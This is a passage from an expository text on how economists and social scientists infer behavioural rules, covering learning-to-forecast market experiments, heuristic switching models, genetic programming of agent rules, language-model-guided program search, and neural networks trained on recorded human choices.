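The first three terms are a weighted average of the last price, the person's own last forecast and the equilibrium price of 60. The fourth adds a fraction $\gamma$ of the last price change, and $\nu_t$ is noise. Suppose the last price was 70, the price before it was 66, and the person's last forecast was 64. Someone with $\alpha_1=1$ and $\gamma=0$ repeats the last price and forecasts 70. Someone with $\alpha_1=\alpha_2=0.5$ and $\gamma=0$ has adaptive expectations: they move their old forecast part of the way towards the latest price, and forecast 67. With $\alpha_1=0.5$, $\alpha_2=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.67$, the forecast is about 68.9.

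The researchers estimated the equation separately for each person by ordinary least squares. They left out the opening rounds, when most of the group's forecasts were still more than 5 per cent away from the price, and removed statistically insignificant terms one at a time. The average $\gamma$ was 0.67 under positive feedback and zero under negative feedback. When the price had just risen by 3 points, the average person in a positive-feedback market added about 2 points to the forecast.

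Participants differ in ways that the average estimates don't show. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, plotted the estimates for every participant before comparing them with those for language models. Under positive feedback, all participants followed trends to some extent, but they fell into two clusters. One started from the last price and added the trend, while the other also gave weight to earlier forecasts. Under negative feedback, the estimates were scattered with no clear pattern.

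The zero under negative feedback is less informative than the 0.67. Once the price has settled near 60, repeating the last price and always forecasting 60 give nearly the same answers, and there are few trends to follow or ignore. The data can then barely separate the parameters, which is the identification problem again. Prices moved more in the opening rounds, but people were still working out how the market behaved.

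The experimenters deliberately did not give participants enough information to work out the 60 in the equation, so that it would not become an obvious number to choose. A participant whose estimated rule gives weight to 60 was therefore probably using something close to it, such as the average of past prices.

### A market in which bubbles formed

Forecasts in the first experiment rarely strayed far from 60. Hommes and three colleagues gave bubbles more room in an experiment they published in 2008. Participants advised a pension fund on an asset that paid an average dividend of 3 guilders a round, while a safe investment paid 5 per cent interest. The price was

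$$p_t=\frac{1}{1.05}\,\big(\bar p^{e}_{t+1}+3\big)$$

where $\bar p^{e}_{t+1}$ is the average forecast of the next round's price. The fundamental value is $3/0.05=60$, and this time participants had the numbers to calculate it. The slope is again 20/21, but each person had to forecast two rounds beyond the last known price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, who later ran the experiment with language models, note that forecasts could go as high as 1,000, and that people learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

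The six groups typically produced long bubbles followed by crashes. In one, the price climbed for more than 25 rounds to nearly 1,000 and then fell almost to zero. Such a climb requires people to keep forecasting prices well above the latest one. If the average forecast is 800, the price is only about 765, because the dividend of 3 offsets very little of the 5 per cent interest.

Extrapolation explains the fast climb in prices much better than the "rational bubble" that economic theory allows, in which everyone correctly expects the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5 per cent a round. A rational bubble that began at a price of 100 would take about 65 rounds to reach 1,000, longer than the experiment lasted.

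### Switching between four heuristics

An earlier version of the asset market, from 2005, capped forecasts at 100 and included a robot trader in ten of its fourteen groups that always forecast the fundamental value. Seven of those groups faced the same market, with a fundamental value of 60, yet the price moved steadily towards 60 in two, oscillated steadily in two, and oscillated with shrinking swings in two more. In the seventh, it dropped suddenly when someone forecast 5.25, probably a typing error for 55.25. A single rule can reproduce any one of these patterns but cannot explain why identical markets produced different ones.

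Anufriev and Hommes (2012), in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*, explain the differences with a model in which people switch between four heuristics. Each heuristic is a rounded version of a rule estimated for participants in the 2005 experiment, where simple equations of the kind above fitted 63 of the 84 participants. The last column assumes that the last price was 70, the price before it 66, the last forecast 64, and the average of all past prices 60.

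| Heuristic | Forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.65 of the last price plus 0.35 of the last forecast | 67.9 |
| Weak trend-following | Last price plus 0.4 of the last change | 71.6 |
| Strong trend-following | Last price plus 1.3 of the last change | 75.2 |
| Anchoring and adjustment | Midpoint between the average past price and the last price, plus the last change | 69.0 |

The fourth heuristic forecasts a fall here even though the price is still rising, because the average of past prices lowers the forecast.

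Each heuristic $h$ has a score $u_{h,t}$, which drops with its squared forecasting error and retains part of its earlier value:

$$u_{h,t-1}=-\big(p_{t-1}-p^{e}_{h,t-1}\big)^2+\eta\,u_{h,t-2}$$

Its share of the population then follows the Brock–Hommes switching formula, with some inertia added:

$$n_{h,t}=\delta\,n_{h,t-1}+(1-\delta)\,\frac{\exp(\beta u_{h,t-1})}{\sum_k\exp(\beta u_{k,t-1})}$$

The memory parameter is $\eta$, $\delta$ is the fraction of people who keep their current heuristic in a given round, and $\beta$ is the intensity of choice. Anufriev and Hommes set $\eta$ to 0.7, $\delta$ to 0.9 and $\beta$ to 0.4 after some trial and error.

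Suppose each heuristic starts with a quarter of the population, and the price in the example is 69. Anchoring and adjustment predicted this exactly, while strong trend-following was wrong by 6.2. Among the 10 per cent of people who reconsider, 59 per cent choose anchoring and adjustment, and almost nobody chooses strong trend-following. In the whole population, the share using anchoring and adjustment therefore rises to 28.4 per cent, and the share using strong trend-following falls to 22.5 per cent. It takes many such rounds for one heuristic to dominate.

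Under positive feedback, a popular heuristic tends to produce prices that it forecasts well. If many people are adaptive, the price moves smoothly and adaptive forecasts are accurate. If many people follow trends, they create a trend and earn more by following it. Small differences in the opening rounds can therefore lead identical markets to different outcomes. In the group with the large bubble, strong trend-following reached a share of more than 90 per cent after 25 rounds. When forecasts reached the limit of 1,000 and the trend broke, the share of strong trend-following collapsed, and anchoring and adjustment took over.

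Some participants' forecasts suggest that they switched heuristics. One person repeated the last price for 24 rounds and then began to extrapolate. Another first forecast 60, the correct fundamental value, but gave it up after four rounds because the others expected less and the price stayed well below 60. But a third kept extrapolating strongly until the last few rounds despite large losses at every turning point. These experiments recorded forecasts, so the heuristics behind them had to be inferred. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, ran the first experiment in which people chose directly between two heuristics, a stabilising one that cost money and a cheap one that destabilised the market.

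### How well the switching model fits

Anufriev and Hommes compared the model with other models in 20 groups, 14 from the 2005 experiment and six from the 2008 one. Each model forecast the next price from the actual prices up to that point. The table gives mean squared errors for four typical groups, with the most accurate single heuristic in each group chosen after the fact.

| Model | Price converges | Steady oscillation | Shrinking oscillation | Large bubble |
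|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational expectations (always 60) | 10.82 | 9.32 | 300.99 | 138,314 |
| Most accurate single heuristic | 0.04 | 0.66 | 66.26 | 2,909 |
| Four heuristics with fixed equal shares | 0.17 | 0.66 | 67.66 | 7,460 |
| Switching model, standard parameters | 0.11 | 0.29 | 41.34 | 2,931 |
| Switching model, fitted to the group | 0.03 | 0.16 | 35.35 | 2,815 |

Rational expectations did worst in every group. The most accurate single heuristic was the adaptive rule in the first, anchoring and adjustment in the next two, and strong trend-following in the last. But the switching model did well in all four with the same parameters. When Anufriev and Hommes fitted the switching model's three parameters to each group, it was the most accurate model in 19 of the 20 groups.

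One-step forecasts are an easy test because the price rarely moves far in one round. Repeating the last price gave an error of 0.05 in the converging group. When Anufriev and Hommes ran the model for all 50 rounds without feeding in actual prices, it reproduced the three patterns only after they had chosen suitable starting shares, and the size and timing of the oscillations were hard to match.

In an out-of-sample test, the model was repeatedly fitted to 40 rounds and used to forecast the next two. The benchmark was an AR(2), a statistical equation that forecasts each price from the previous two and also has three parameters. At least one version of the switching model, fitted or standard, beat the AR(2) both one and two rounds ahead in 16 of the 20 groups. In the large bubble, the switching model's squared error one round ahead was 2,258, compared with 11,881 for the AR(2). In one oscillating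 group, the fitted version was less accurate than the standard one, a sign of overfitting.

The switching model has an advantage on the 14 groups from 2005, because the coefficients in its four heuristics came from participants in those groups. The six groups from 2008 are a fairer test of whether the heuristics carry over to a new market. The model did well in most of them, but the AR(2) was more accurate at one or both horizons in two groups, and strong trend-following alone fitted better than the model in one group.

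The modeller also chooses the menu of heuristics. *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* (Hommes, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the equilibrium price changed suddenly twice. The menu that fitted it included a contrarian rule, which forecasts a fall after a price rise. In 2019, Anufriev, Hommes and Tomasz Makarewicz relied less on judgement by letting each simulated person search for good coefficients with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more accurate rules and randomly alters some of them. Under negative feedback, the typical person ended up with adaptive expectations, giving equal weight to the last price and the last forecast. Under positive feedback, the typical rule took a starting value based almost entirely on the last price and added 0.9 of the last price change. The modellers still chose the form of the equation, but the search produced the difference between the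 two markets.

### Are students in small groups like investors?

Real markets have thousands of participants, many of them professionals with their own or their clients' money at stake. In a group of six, one person's mistake can move the price, and in one positive-feedback group a single wild forecast in round 7 disrupted the market for several rounds. Such mistakes would mostly cancel out in a large group, but a shared tendency to follow trends would not. Hommes reports that the results were robust in an asset market with about 100 participants, created by linking two laboratories.

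Surveys of professional forecasters provide some evidence on the second part of the objection, though no experiment with professional investors settles it. According to Hommes's earlier survey of the field, financial experts who forecast exchange rates tend to extrapolate trends over horizons of up to three months, but expect rates to return towards fundamental values over six months to a year. Their reliance on each method also changes over time. In other surveys, both institutional and individual investors become more optimistic after the stock market has risen.

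This supports trend-following as a description of short-term expectations, but also shows a gap in the laboratory rules. Participants forecast only one or two rounds ahead, so the estimates contain little information about how people form the longer-term expectations that matter when they buy a house or build a factory. The heuristics may also not describe everyone. Gregory Mankiw and colleagues found that American consumers' inflation expectations were consistent with neither rational nor adaptive expectations.

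Economists have also fitted models with fundamentalists and trend-followers to stock prices, exchange rates, gold and oil, and most found that the shares of the two types change over time. These results are weaker evidence than the surveys, because researchers often cannot tell from prices alone which set of rules produced them.

Laboratory markets can also test the Lucas critique. Tiziana Assenza and colleagues asked people to forecast inflation and output in a simulated economy whose central bank followed a known type of interest-rate rule. When the bank raised interest rates by 1.005 points for each extra point of inflation, most groups followed trends and inflation exploded. When it raised them by 1.5 points, inflation settled at the target. In the switching model, this reflects a shift towards adaptive expectations. A trend-following rule estimated under the weak policy would therefore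 have given a badly wrong forecast for the strong one. The switching model could account for both outcomes because the shares of its four heuristics change, which suggests using it instead of the average estimate of 0.67 when policy is expected to change.

The number 0.67 is also hard to transfer because a laboratory round has no length in calendar time. Households in the Washington housing model act as if 16 per cent of the past year's price growth will continue, and those in the British version expect half of it to continue. The experiments support the assumption that people extrapolate, but they cannot show which of these values is right. They also don't show how much someone with a given forecast would buy, since the computer did all the trading.

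## Behavioural rules evolved as short programs

In the laboratory studies, economists chose the form of a forecasting rule and estimated its coefficients from the data. Even the genetic algorithm that Anufriev, Hommes and Makarewicz used could only adjust numbers inside an equation they had written. Other modellers use a computer to search for the form of the rule as well. They choose the pattern they want to explain and list the ingredients a rule may contain, and the computer tries thousands of combinations to find rules whose simulated agents produce the pattern.

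Epstein calls this inverse generative social science. He suggested the idea in a 1992 memo to the president of the Santa Fe Institute and set out a full programme in *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023). The modeller has to specify the target pattern, the building blocks, the ways they may combine, a measure of fit, a search algorithm and a stopping point. Most published examples concern drinking, farming, games or flocks of birds rather than markets, but the method would be the same for an economic model.

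### A rule as a tree

Vu, Probst and colleagues (2019), in *Toward inverse generative social science using multi-objective genetic programming*, applied the method to alcohol use in the United States. Their starting point was a model in which each person's disposition to drink depends on four quantities between 0 and 1. Payoff is the pleasure the person gets from drinking, and autonomy is how far the person ignores social norms. The injunctive norm is how acceptable the person thinks drinking is, and the descriptive norm is how much the person thinks others drink. A human modeller had combined them like this:

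$$\text{disposition}=\text{autonomy}\times\text{payoff}+(1-\text{autonomy})\times\sqrt{\text{injunctive}\times\text{descriptive}}$$

Someone with an autonomy of 0.5, a payoff of 0.6, an injunctive norm of 0.8 and a descriptive norm of 0.2 has a disposition of 0.5.

To look for alternatives, the team used genetic programming, which evolves computer programs by selection and random variation. The building blocks were the four quantities and six operations, such as addition, multiplication and the square root. The computer stores each rule as a tree, with quantities at the tips and operations where branches join. One rule that evolved was (autonomy × payoff + payoff) × payoff, which has seven nodes:

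```
×
├── +
│   ├── ×
│   │   ├── autonomy
│   │   └── payoff
│   └── payoff
└── payoff
```

This rule gives the same person a disposition of 0.54. A mutation changes one part of the tree at random. If it replaces "autonomy" with "descriptive", the disposition drops to 0.43, and the person now responds to other people's drinking. The whole search works as follows:

1. The computer generates a population of random rules, in this case 450.
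2. It puts each rule into the simulation and runs it. Here the simulation followed 1,000 Americans for 15 years from 1979.
3. It scores each rule by comparing the output with the reference data, which were national survey figures for how many men and women drank, how often and how much.
4. It selects parents, favouring rules with good scores.
5. It applies crossover, in which two parents swap branches. If the rule above swaps its "autonomy × payoff" branch for the square root in (descriptive + √payoff) × payoff, the two offspring are (√payoff + payoff) × payoff and (descriptive + autonomy × payoff) × payoff.
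6. It mutates some of the rules and returns to step 2 with the new generation.

After 50 generations, Vu and colleagues kept the eight rules with the best trade-offs between fit and length, then recalibrated the model's other parameters for each rule. The error is the average gap between the simulation and the survey, relative to a margin for error.

| Rule | Nodes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| payoff | 1 | 1.118 |
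| payoff × payoff | 3 | 0.689 |
| (descriptive + √payoff) × payoff | 6 | 0.599 |
| (autonomy × payoff + payoff) × payoff | 7 | 0.395 |
| Longest rule, with both norms | 16 | 0.407 |

The best rule simplifies to payoff² × (1 + autonomy). It does not depend on what other people do or approve of, although the modellers had built the simulation to test a theory of social norms. They did not consider a difference of 0.012 in the error enough to reject the theory, which seems right.

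### Recovering rules that are already known

A modeller can check such a search by running it on data generated by a known rule, much as in parameter recovery. Greig, Major and colleagues (2023) did this in *Learning Interpretable Logic for Agent-Based Models from Domain Independent Primitives*, using a standard simulation of flocking birds. Each bird starts from its current velocity, matches the velocity of its neighbours, steers away from birds that are very close and heads for the centre of the wider group. It then flies in the resulting direction at a constant speed of 5.

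They ran the simulation with 1,400 birds for 25 steps, which gave 35,000 records of a bird's situation and the velocity it chose next. The search used 23 general mathematical operators and mutation without crossover, and took about eight hours. The best program looked nothing like the original, but multiplying out its terms gives almost the same weights:

| Weight, relative to neighbours' velocity | True rule | Evolved rule |
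|---|---|---|
| Own velocity | 0.875 | 0.874 |
| Position of close neighbours | −0.094 | −0.098 |
| Position of the wider group | 0.0047 | 0.0047 |
| Final speed | 5 | 4.999 |

Only relative weights can be identified, because the constant speed cancels any common factor. The evolved rule also matched the original closely on 1,000 new runs. In a second test, pairs of agents moved their opinions closer together only if those opinions differed by less than 0.2. Three of ten searches got stuck and never found a good rule.

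The flocking test was easier than a real application because the program received the average positions and velocities that the true rule uses, plus only two irrelevant inputs. Someone modelling a household's spending decision doesn't know in advance which inputs are the right ones.

### Human choices in the prisoner's dilemma

*Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* (Nay and Gilligan, 2016) evolved rules to predict individual decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0.

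Their rules are finite-state machines. A player is in a "cooperate" or "defect" state, and a table gives the next state for each combination of moves in the last round. A two-state rule fits into ten binary digits, which a genetic algorithm mutates and recombines. A computer could check all 1,024 such strings, but the algorithm also works for machines with more states, where checking every string soon becomes impossible.

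Nay and Gilligan first simulated about 17 million rounds between players who followed one of two known strategies. Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last move, and grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects and then always defects. The players also made the opposite move by mistake with some probability. When both players made mistakes between 2.5 and 32.5 per cent of the time, the method recovered the strategy perfectly in every trial. At higher rates the method's errors rose quickly, because the moves became nearly random.

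When the players made no mistakes, most of the estimated strategies were wrong in at least two of the six entries that could be checked. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating never stop, so the data contain no information about how either would respond to a defection.

They then evolved a rule on 80 per cent of 135,388 decisions made by people playing for real money in five earlier sets of experiments, and tested it on the rest. The best two-state rule cooperates in the first round and afterwards only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It predicted 82 per cent of the held-out decisions, compared with 77 per cent for tit-for-tat and 72 per cent for grim trigger. Sixteen other published strategies scored between 46 and 77 per cent.

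This is a fair out-of-sample comparison between rules, though the held-out decisions came from the same experiments as the rest. The method fits a single rule to hundreds of people, so the remaining 18 per cent combines mistakes with lasting differences between players. Because the data record individual choices, scoring a rule requires no simulation, and the search took a few seconds on a laptop.

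### Drinking in New York State

Fitting rules to aggregate data is much slower. Vu, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Can Social Norms Explain Long-Term Trends in Alcohol Use?*, needed about three hours on a 36-core computer for each generation of 500 rules, and stopped after 45 generations. They studied New York State, where drinking had varied more than in the country as a whole. Each simulated adult chose how much to drink every day, either from habit or by weighing personal desire against social norms. The search could change how this weighing worked.

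They fitted rules to data for 1985 to 2010 and reserved 2011 to 2015 for validation. They scored each rule on its length and on its largest relative error in any year, measured separately for men and women. The original rule could fit one sex well but not both, and its best compromise had errors of 1.34 for men and 0.68 for women. One evolved rule reduced these to 0.77 and 0.67 with a slightly shorter formula. It also reproduced a rise after 2000 in how often men drank, which the original rule had missed.

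The validation data were a weak test because drinking changed little from 2011 to 2015, so even very simple rules that predict no change did fairly well. Some of the longest rules did badly, a sign of overfitting. The evolved compromise was still among the best, but its lead had shrunk.

The evolved rule also conflicts with psychological research. It implies that people with low autonomy, who should be the most sensitive to social norms, drink less when they think others drink more, but studies consistently find that people drink more when they think drinking is common. Vu and colleagues concluded that the original rule agreed better with the evidence overall, and that only better data on autonomy could show whether the new finding was real.

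### Many rules for one pattern

The New York search ended with 157 rules, none of which beat another on all three scores. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, go further and argue that infinitely many rules can produce any aggregate pattern perfectly, so nobody can choose between them from the output alone.

Some of this variety is harmless, because different programs can express the same rule. In one flocking run, the two best programs had very different code, but the second-best, once multiplied out, has almost the same weights as the true rule. When Chesney and colleagues evolved a rule that shares resources equally, they got a long inequality that always reduces to "take 1".

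Evolved rules that give similar results but work differently from the original are a more serious problem. Chesney and colleagues also took Epstein's model of civil unrest, in which citizens riot if their grievance sufficiently exceeds their risk aversion times the probability of arrest. They evolved a replacement rule from 122,160 simulated records, which scored 98 per cent and produced riots that were hard to tell from the originals. But the new rule leaves out risk aversion. It depends partly on whether the citizen has just moved, and on whether the number of police times the probability of arrest equals the citizen's jail term. If citizens became more afraid of arrest, riots would decrease under the original rule but would not change directly under the evolved one.

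One response is to penalise length, since short rules are easier to understand and less prone to overfitting. When Greig and colleagues tried this, the penalty produced much shorter rules for the opinion model but not for the flocking model, and strong penalties stopped the search from improving. An early version that also penalised redundant code halted progress completely, perhaps because later mutations can build on redundant code. People also may not follow the shortest rule that fits the data.

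Requiring a rule to fit several patterns at once is more effective. The longest rule in the New York study had an error of only 0.76 for men but 4.79 for women, so a search that used only men's data would have rated it highly. This requirement does not remove every implausible rule, because the rule with the doubtful account of autonomy fitted both sexes.

Epstein regards the surviving rules as a result in themselves, "an embarrassment of riches, not an embarrassment". He compares them to the different models forecasters use to show a hurricane's possible paths. If the rules lead to different predictions about whether a policy would increase drinking, officials should know.

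Researchers can also look for components that successful rules share. Chathika Gunaratne and Ivan Garibay did this with the Artificial Anasazi model, which simulates ancient farming households in an Arizona valley and compares their number with the archaeological record. They evolved rules for choosing farm sites, repeated the search many times, and analysed which components appeared in successful rules. In a later study of an irrigation experiment, Miranda and colleagues examined 10,000 evolved rules in a similar way. Repeating the search matters because rules in one population share ancestors, so a component may be common only because one successful early rule contained it. Even across many runs, a component's frequency is not the probability that real people use it.

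When rules fit the existing data equally well, only new data from situations where their predictions differ can separate them. Tit-for-tat and Nay and Gilligan's evolved rule make the same prediction except after a round in which the player defected and the opponent cooperated. Tit-for-tat then cooperates and the evolved rule defects. Experimenters can make this situation more common by reversing some moves at random, as Drew Fudenberg and colleagues did in one of the experiments that supplied the data.

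### Language models that propose the changes

Random mutation is wasteful, because most changes to a program make it worse. Some researchers now use large language models to propose the changes instead. An early example is FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023 for mathematical problems. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, to search for programs that predict how players behave in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The search starts with a program that chooses each move with equal probability, the equilibrium strategy in game theory. A language model then receives a program, a few earlier ones and their scores, and instructions to raise the score. An inner search fits each new program's parameters. Castro and colleagues had used FunSearch in the same way in 2025 to write models of cognition.

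The language model writes the rule, which then runs as ordinary code, unlike in simulations where a language model makes each decision. The inner search also removes a weakness of the 2019 alcohol study, which judged every new rule with parameters tuned to the original one. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026) adds a statistical basis for comparing programs. It scores each program by how probable the data are under that program, and estimates the program's parameters by neural posterior estimation, the method that Dyer and colleagues used for stock market models.

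Because language models have learned existing theories of behaviour from their training data, they are more likely than random mutation to propose rules that a psychologist would recognise. The same knowledge may steer the search towards familiar theories. Using a language model also makes the range of possible rules harder to state, because there is no written list of building blocks.

### Who chooses the building blocks?

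Epstein acknowledges that the modeller still makes design choices, but about a rule's components rather than the finished rule, and that these choices can determine the result. In one of his examples, Gunaratne and colleagues looked for rules that would keep the neighbourhoods in Schelling's city mixed. Rules could use the racial mix, the average age of the neighbourhood, the distance of a move, a preference for isolation, the neighbours' satisfaction and each household's past tendency to move. The winning rule combined race with the tendency to move and scored 0.305 out of a possible 0.333. Schelling's own rule, which uses race alone, scored 0.061. The other nine rules in the top ten did not use the tendency to move, and the best of them scored 0.226. Without that component, the researchers would have reported a different and much more complicated rule.

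Chesney and colleagues say there is little theoretical guidance on which building blocks to include. Taking them from an established theory, as in the alcohol studies, keeps the rules interpretable but excludes any influence the theory omits. General mathematical operators are less restrictive, but the modeller still has to choose the inputs and the measure of fit. In all the studies in Epstein's collection, every agent follows the same evolved rule.

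The modeller therefore still has discretion, but it is easier to check. Readers can see the list of building blocks, and a critic can add one and run the search again, whereas people who write rules by hand usually leave no record of the alternatives they rejected. A longer list gives the search more ways to fit the data by accident, so critics who ask for more building blocks should also ask for more data that the search has not used.

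## Neural networks trained on recorded choices

Evolving a rule requires the modeller to list its building blocks, but training a neural network does not. A neural network is a flexible function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match recorded examples. Given enough examples, it can approximate almost any rule. But the learned rule is stored in the weights instead of written as a formula, so the modeller can run it but not read it.

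### Imitating simulated agents

Researchers can test whether a network is able to learn a behavioural rule by training it on simulated agents, whose rules they already know. Cozzi, Pangallo and colleagues (2025) did this for Schelling's segregation model and a predator-prey model in *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks*. Their network predicts what a single agent will do next from its own state and the states of the agents it interacts with, whereas most surrogate models predict a summary of the whole simulation, such as average growth.

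The first part, a graph network, condenses an agent's surroundings into a fixed list of numbers. If $z_i$ is the state of agent $i$ (in Schelling's city, its race and position) and $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, the summary is

$$g_i=f\Big(z_i,\;\operatorname*{mean}_{j\in N_i} z_j\Big)$$

where $f$ is a small neural network. An average works for any number of neighbours in any order. It also suits Schelling's households, which react to the share of neighbours like themselves and not to the number.

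The second part, a diffusion model, draws the agent's next state at random. Cozzi and colleagues needed randomness because a dissatisfied household may move to any of many empty cells. A network trained to give one best guess would learn the average of these destinations, which could be a spot in the middle of the city where few households go. Image generators use diffusion models for a similar reason. In training, the computer adds random noise $\epsilon$ to an agent's true next state, and the network $\epsilon_\phi$ learns to estimate that noise by minimising

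$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\phi(\tilde z_i,\,\tau,\,z_i,\,g_i)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde z_i$ is the noisy state and $\tau$ is the amount of noise. To simulate an agent, the computer starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in 100 steps. Different starting noise should lead a dissatisfied household to different empty cells, but should always lead a satisfied household back to its current home.

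To learn a distribution, the network needs examples of the different outcomes that could follow the same state. Cozzi and colleagues therefore continued each state of the original simulation 500 times with different random numbers. One continuation became the starting point for the next step, and the others served only as examples. Ten steps took about 5,000 continuations, whereas continuing every branch would have taken about $10^{27}$.

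They trained the network on the first 10 steps and tested it on the next 25. They also trained a version without the graph part, which received the states of all the agents in one long list. Schelling's city had 1,950 households and thresholds of 62.5, 75 or 87.5 per cent. With the two lower thresholds, the full network's households formed segregated clusters, as in the original, while the version without the graph part left the city almost randomly mixed. The full network's symmetric percentage error for the number of satisfied households, where 0 is a perfect match, stayed below 0.2. Its advantage was largest at the middle threshold, where about half the households were dissatisfied. At the other two, almost everyone stayed or almost everyone moved, so a rule that ignored the neighbours was nearly right.

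The predator–prey model had 2,048 animals, which moved, reproduced or died with probabilities that depended on whether the other species was next to them. In the setting with the most complex cycles, the network reproduced the timing and height of both population peaks with an error of about 0.08. Cozzi and colleagues also checked individual animals by measuring the distance between the true and predicted probabilities of each event. For the random events, this distance was below 0.09 in all four settings. Without the graph part of the network, it averaged about 0.2 and often reached 0.7 or 0.8.

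These are good results, but the test was much easier than learning from real households. The data came from programs with known rules, and the researchers told the network which agents interacted. They could also replay a simulated step 500 times, which nobody can do with a real household's month. A survey records what each family did once, so a researcher would have to pool similar families and assume that they follow the same rule. Cozzi and colleagues also trained a separate network for each threshold, so their results do not show what a network would do if the households became more tolerant. They suggest adding such parameters as inputs.

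### Estimating what nobody recorded

Real records usually lack some of the agents' states as well. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona use "initialisation" for setting the agents' starting states and "data assimilation" for estimating their states over time. In *On learning agent-based models from data*, Monti, Pangallo and colleagues (2023) addressed unknown states while keeping a hand-written rule.

Monti and colleagues model a city in which buyers prefer neighbourhoods with rich residents. The researcher sees the average price and number of sales in each neighbourhood, but not the residents' incomes. A high price suggests that richer buyers have moved in. To use this information, they replaced an auction that the highest bidder won with a lottery that favours higher bids, which makes the model smoother, as differentiable models require. At each time step, the algorithm calculates how probable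 each possible mix of buyers is, given its current guess about who lived where at the start. It then adjusts the guess to make the observed prices and sales more probable, and goes through the whole history several times.

Monti and colleagues tested this on ten artificial histories from the original model, with five neighbourhoods, three income classes and 20 steps. They measured accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation explained, where 1 is perfect. The algorithm matched prices almost exactly (0.95) and estimated buyers' incomes well (0.74) but residents' incomes poorly (0.28). The score for residents' incomes rose to 0.57 when the data came from the smoother model, which fits the algorithm's assumptions exactly. Errors in the starting guess carry forward through every later step, and sometimes several starting populations fit the prices and sales equally well, so a near-perfect match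 to prices is weak evidence that the simulated residents are right.

Forecasts based on the estimates still had smaller errors over the next five steps than forecasts that assumed no change, placed richer residents in expensive neighbourhoods, or used the best of 1,000 simulated histories. But the test data came from the smoother model, so the rule was correct by construction.

*Automatic Calibration Framework of Agent-Based Models for Dynamic and Heterogeneous Parameters* (2022) applied a related idea to South Korea's actual housing market. It let unobserved quantities such as willingness to pay differ between groups of agents, and let others, such as the share of agents taking part in the market, change over time. The average error fell from 76.5 per cent with manual calibration to 21.9 per cent. However, extra adjustable parameters nearly always improve a fit, and nobody had recorded how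 much these households were willing to pay, so the lower error doesn't show that the estimates were correct.

### Strategic choices in 2,416 games

In laboratories, researchers record people's choices and know exactly what information they had. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) collected 93,460 decisions from 4,673 Americans. Each person played 20 different games against 20 different opponents. Each player had two options, and the payoffs, between 1 and 50 cents, depended on both players' choices. The players received no feedback between games, so the data describe first reactions and not learning.

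The neural network took a game's eight payoffs as input and predicted the share of people who would choose each option. Zhu and colleagues compared it with theories from behavioural game theory, most of which combine three ideas: people think only a few steps ahead, respond to payoffs with some randomness, and dislike risk. In the simplest version, a player treats the opponent's choice as a coin toss and picks option A with probability

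$$p(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\,[EU(A)-EU(B)]}}$$

where $EU$ is the expected utility of an option and a low $\eta$ means noisy choices. Suppose A pays 40 or 10 cents, depending on the opponent, and B always pays 20. Leaving out risk aversion, A is worth 5 cents more on average. The player chooses A 73 per cent of the time if $\eta$ is 0.2, and 56 per cent of the time if it is 0.05.

They fitted the models to most of the games and tested them on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits.

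| Model | $R^2$ on held-out games |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, in which each choice is the best reply to the other | 0.22 |
| One step of reasoning, noise and risk aversion | 0.75 |
| Two steps, plus separate beliefs about the opponent's noise | 0.79 |
| The same formula, with a network setting both noise levels for each game | 0.88 |
| Neural network alone | 0.92 |

The Nash equilibrium had a larger squared error than guessing that half the players would choose each option. It often predicts that everyone will make the same choice, and real players seldom do.

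The fourth model is a hybrid that keeps the readable formula but lets $\eta$ differ between games. Zhu and colleagues then looked for features of the games that explained the differences. Choices were noisier when a game needed more steps of reasoning, and less noisy when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer and were less sure of their choices in games that were complex by these measures. The hybrid trained on the first experiment scored 0.89 on the new games, compared with 0.81 for the best hand-written theory.

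The readable features explained only a third of the variation in noise, which leaves much of the hybrid's behaviour hidden in its network. All the models also predict the average behaviour of many people, so a modeller who needs a thousand different traders would still have to decide how they differ and how they change after a loss.

### One network for 160 experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to model many kinds of behaviour with one network. They gathered 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as plain text. They then trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices in these texts, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of additional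 ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's choice. Lower is better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Hand-written theories |
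|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, compared with about 57 per cent for the hand-written theories, and it did better than the theories in all but one experiment. But the comparison put the theories at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit them to each person separately, and here they were used to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. Centaur could adapt to each new person because its input included that person's earlier choices.

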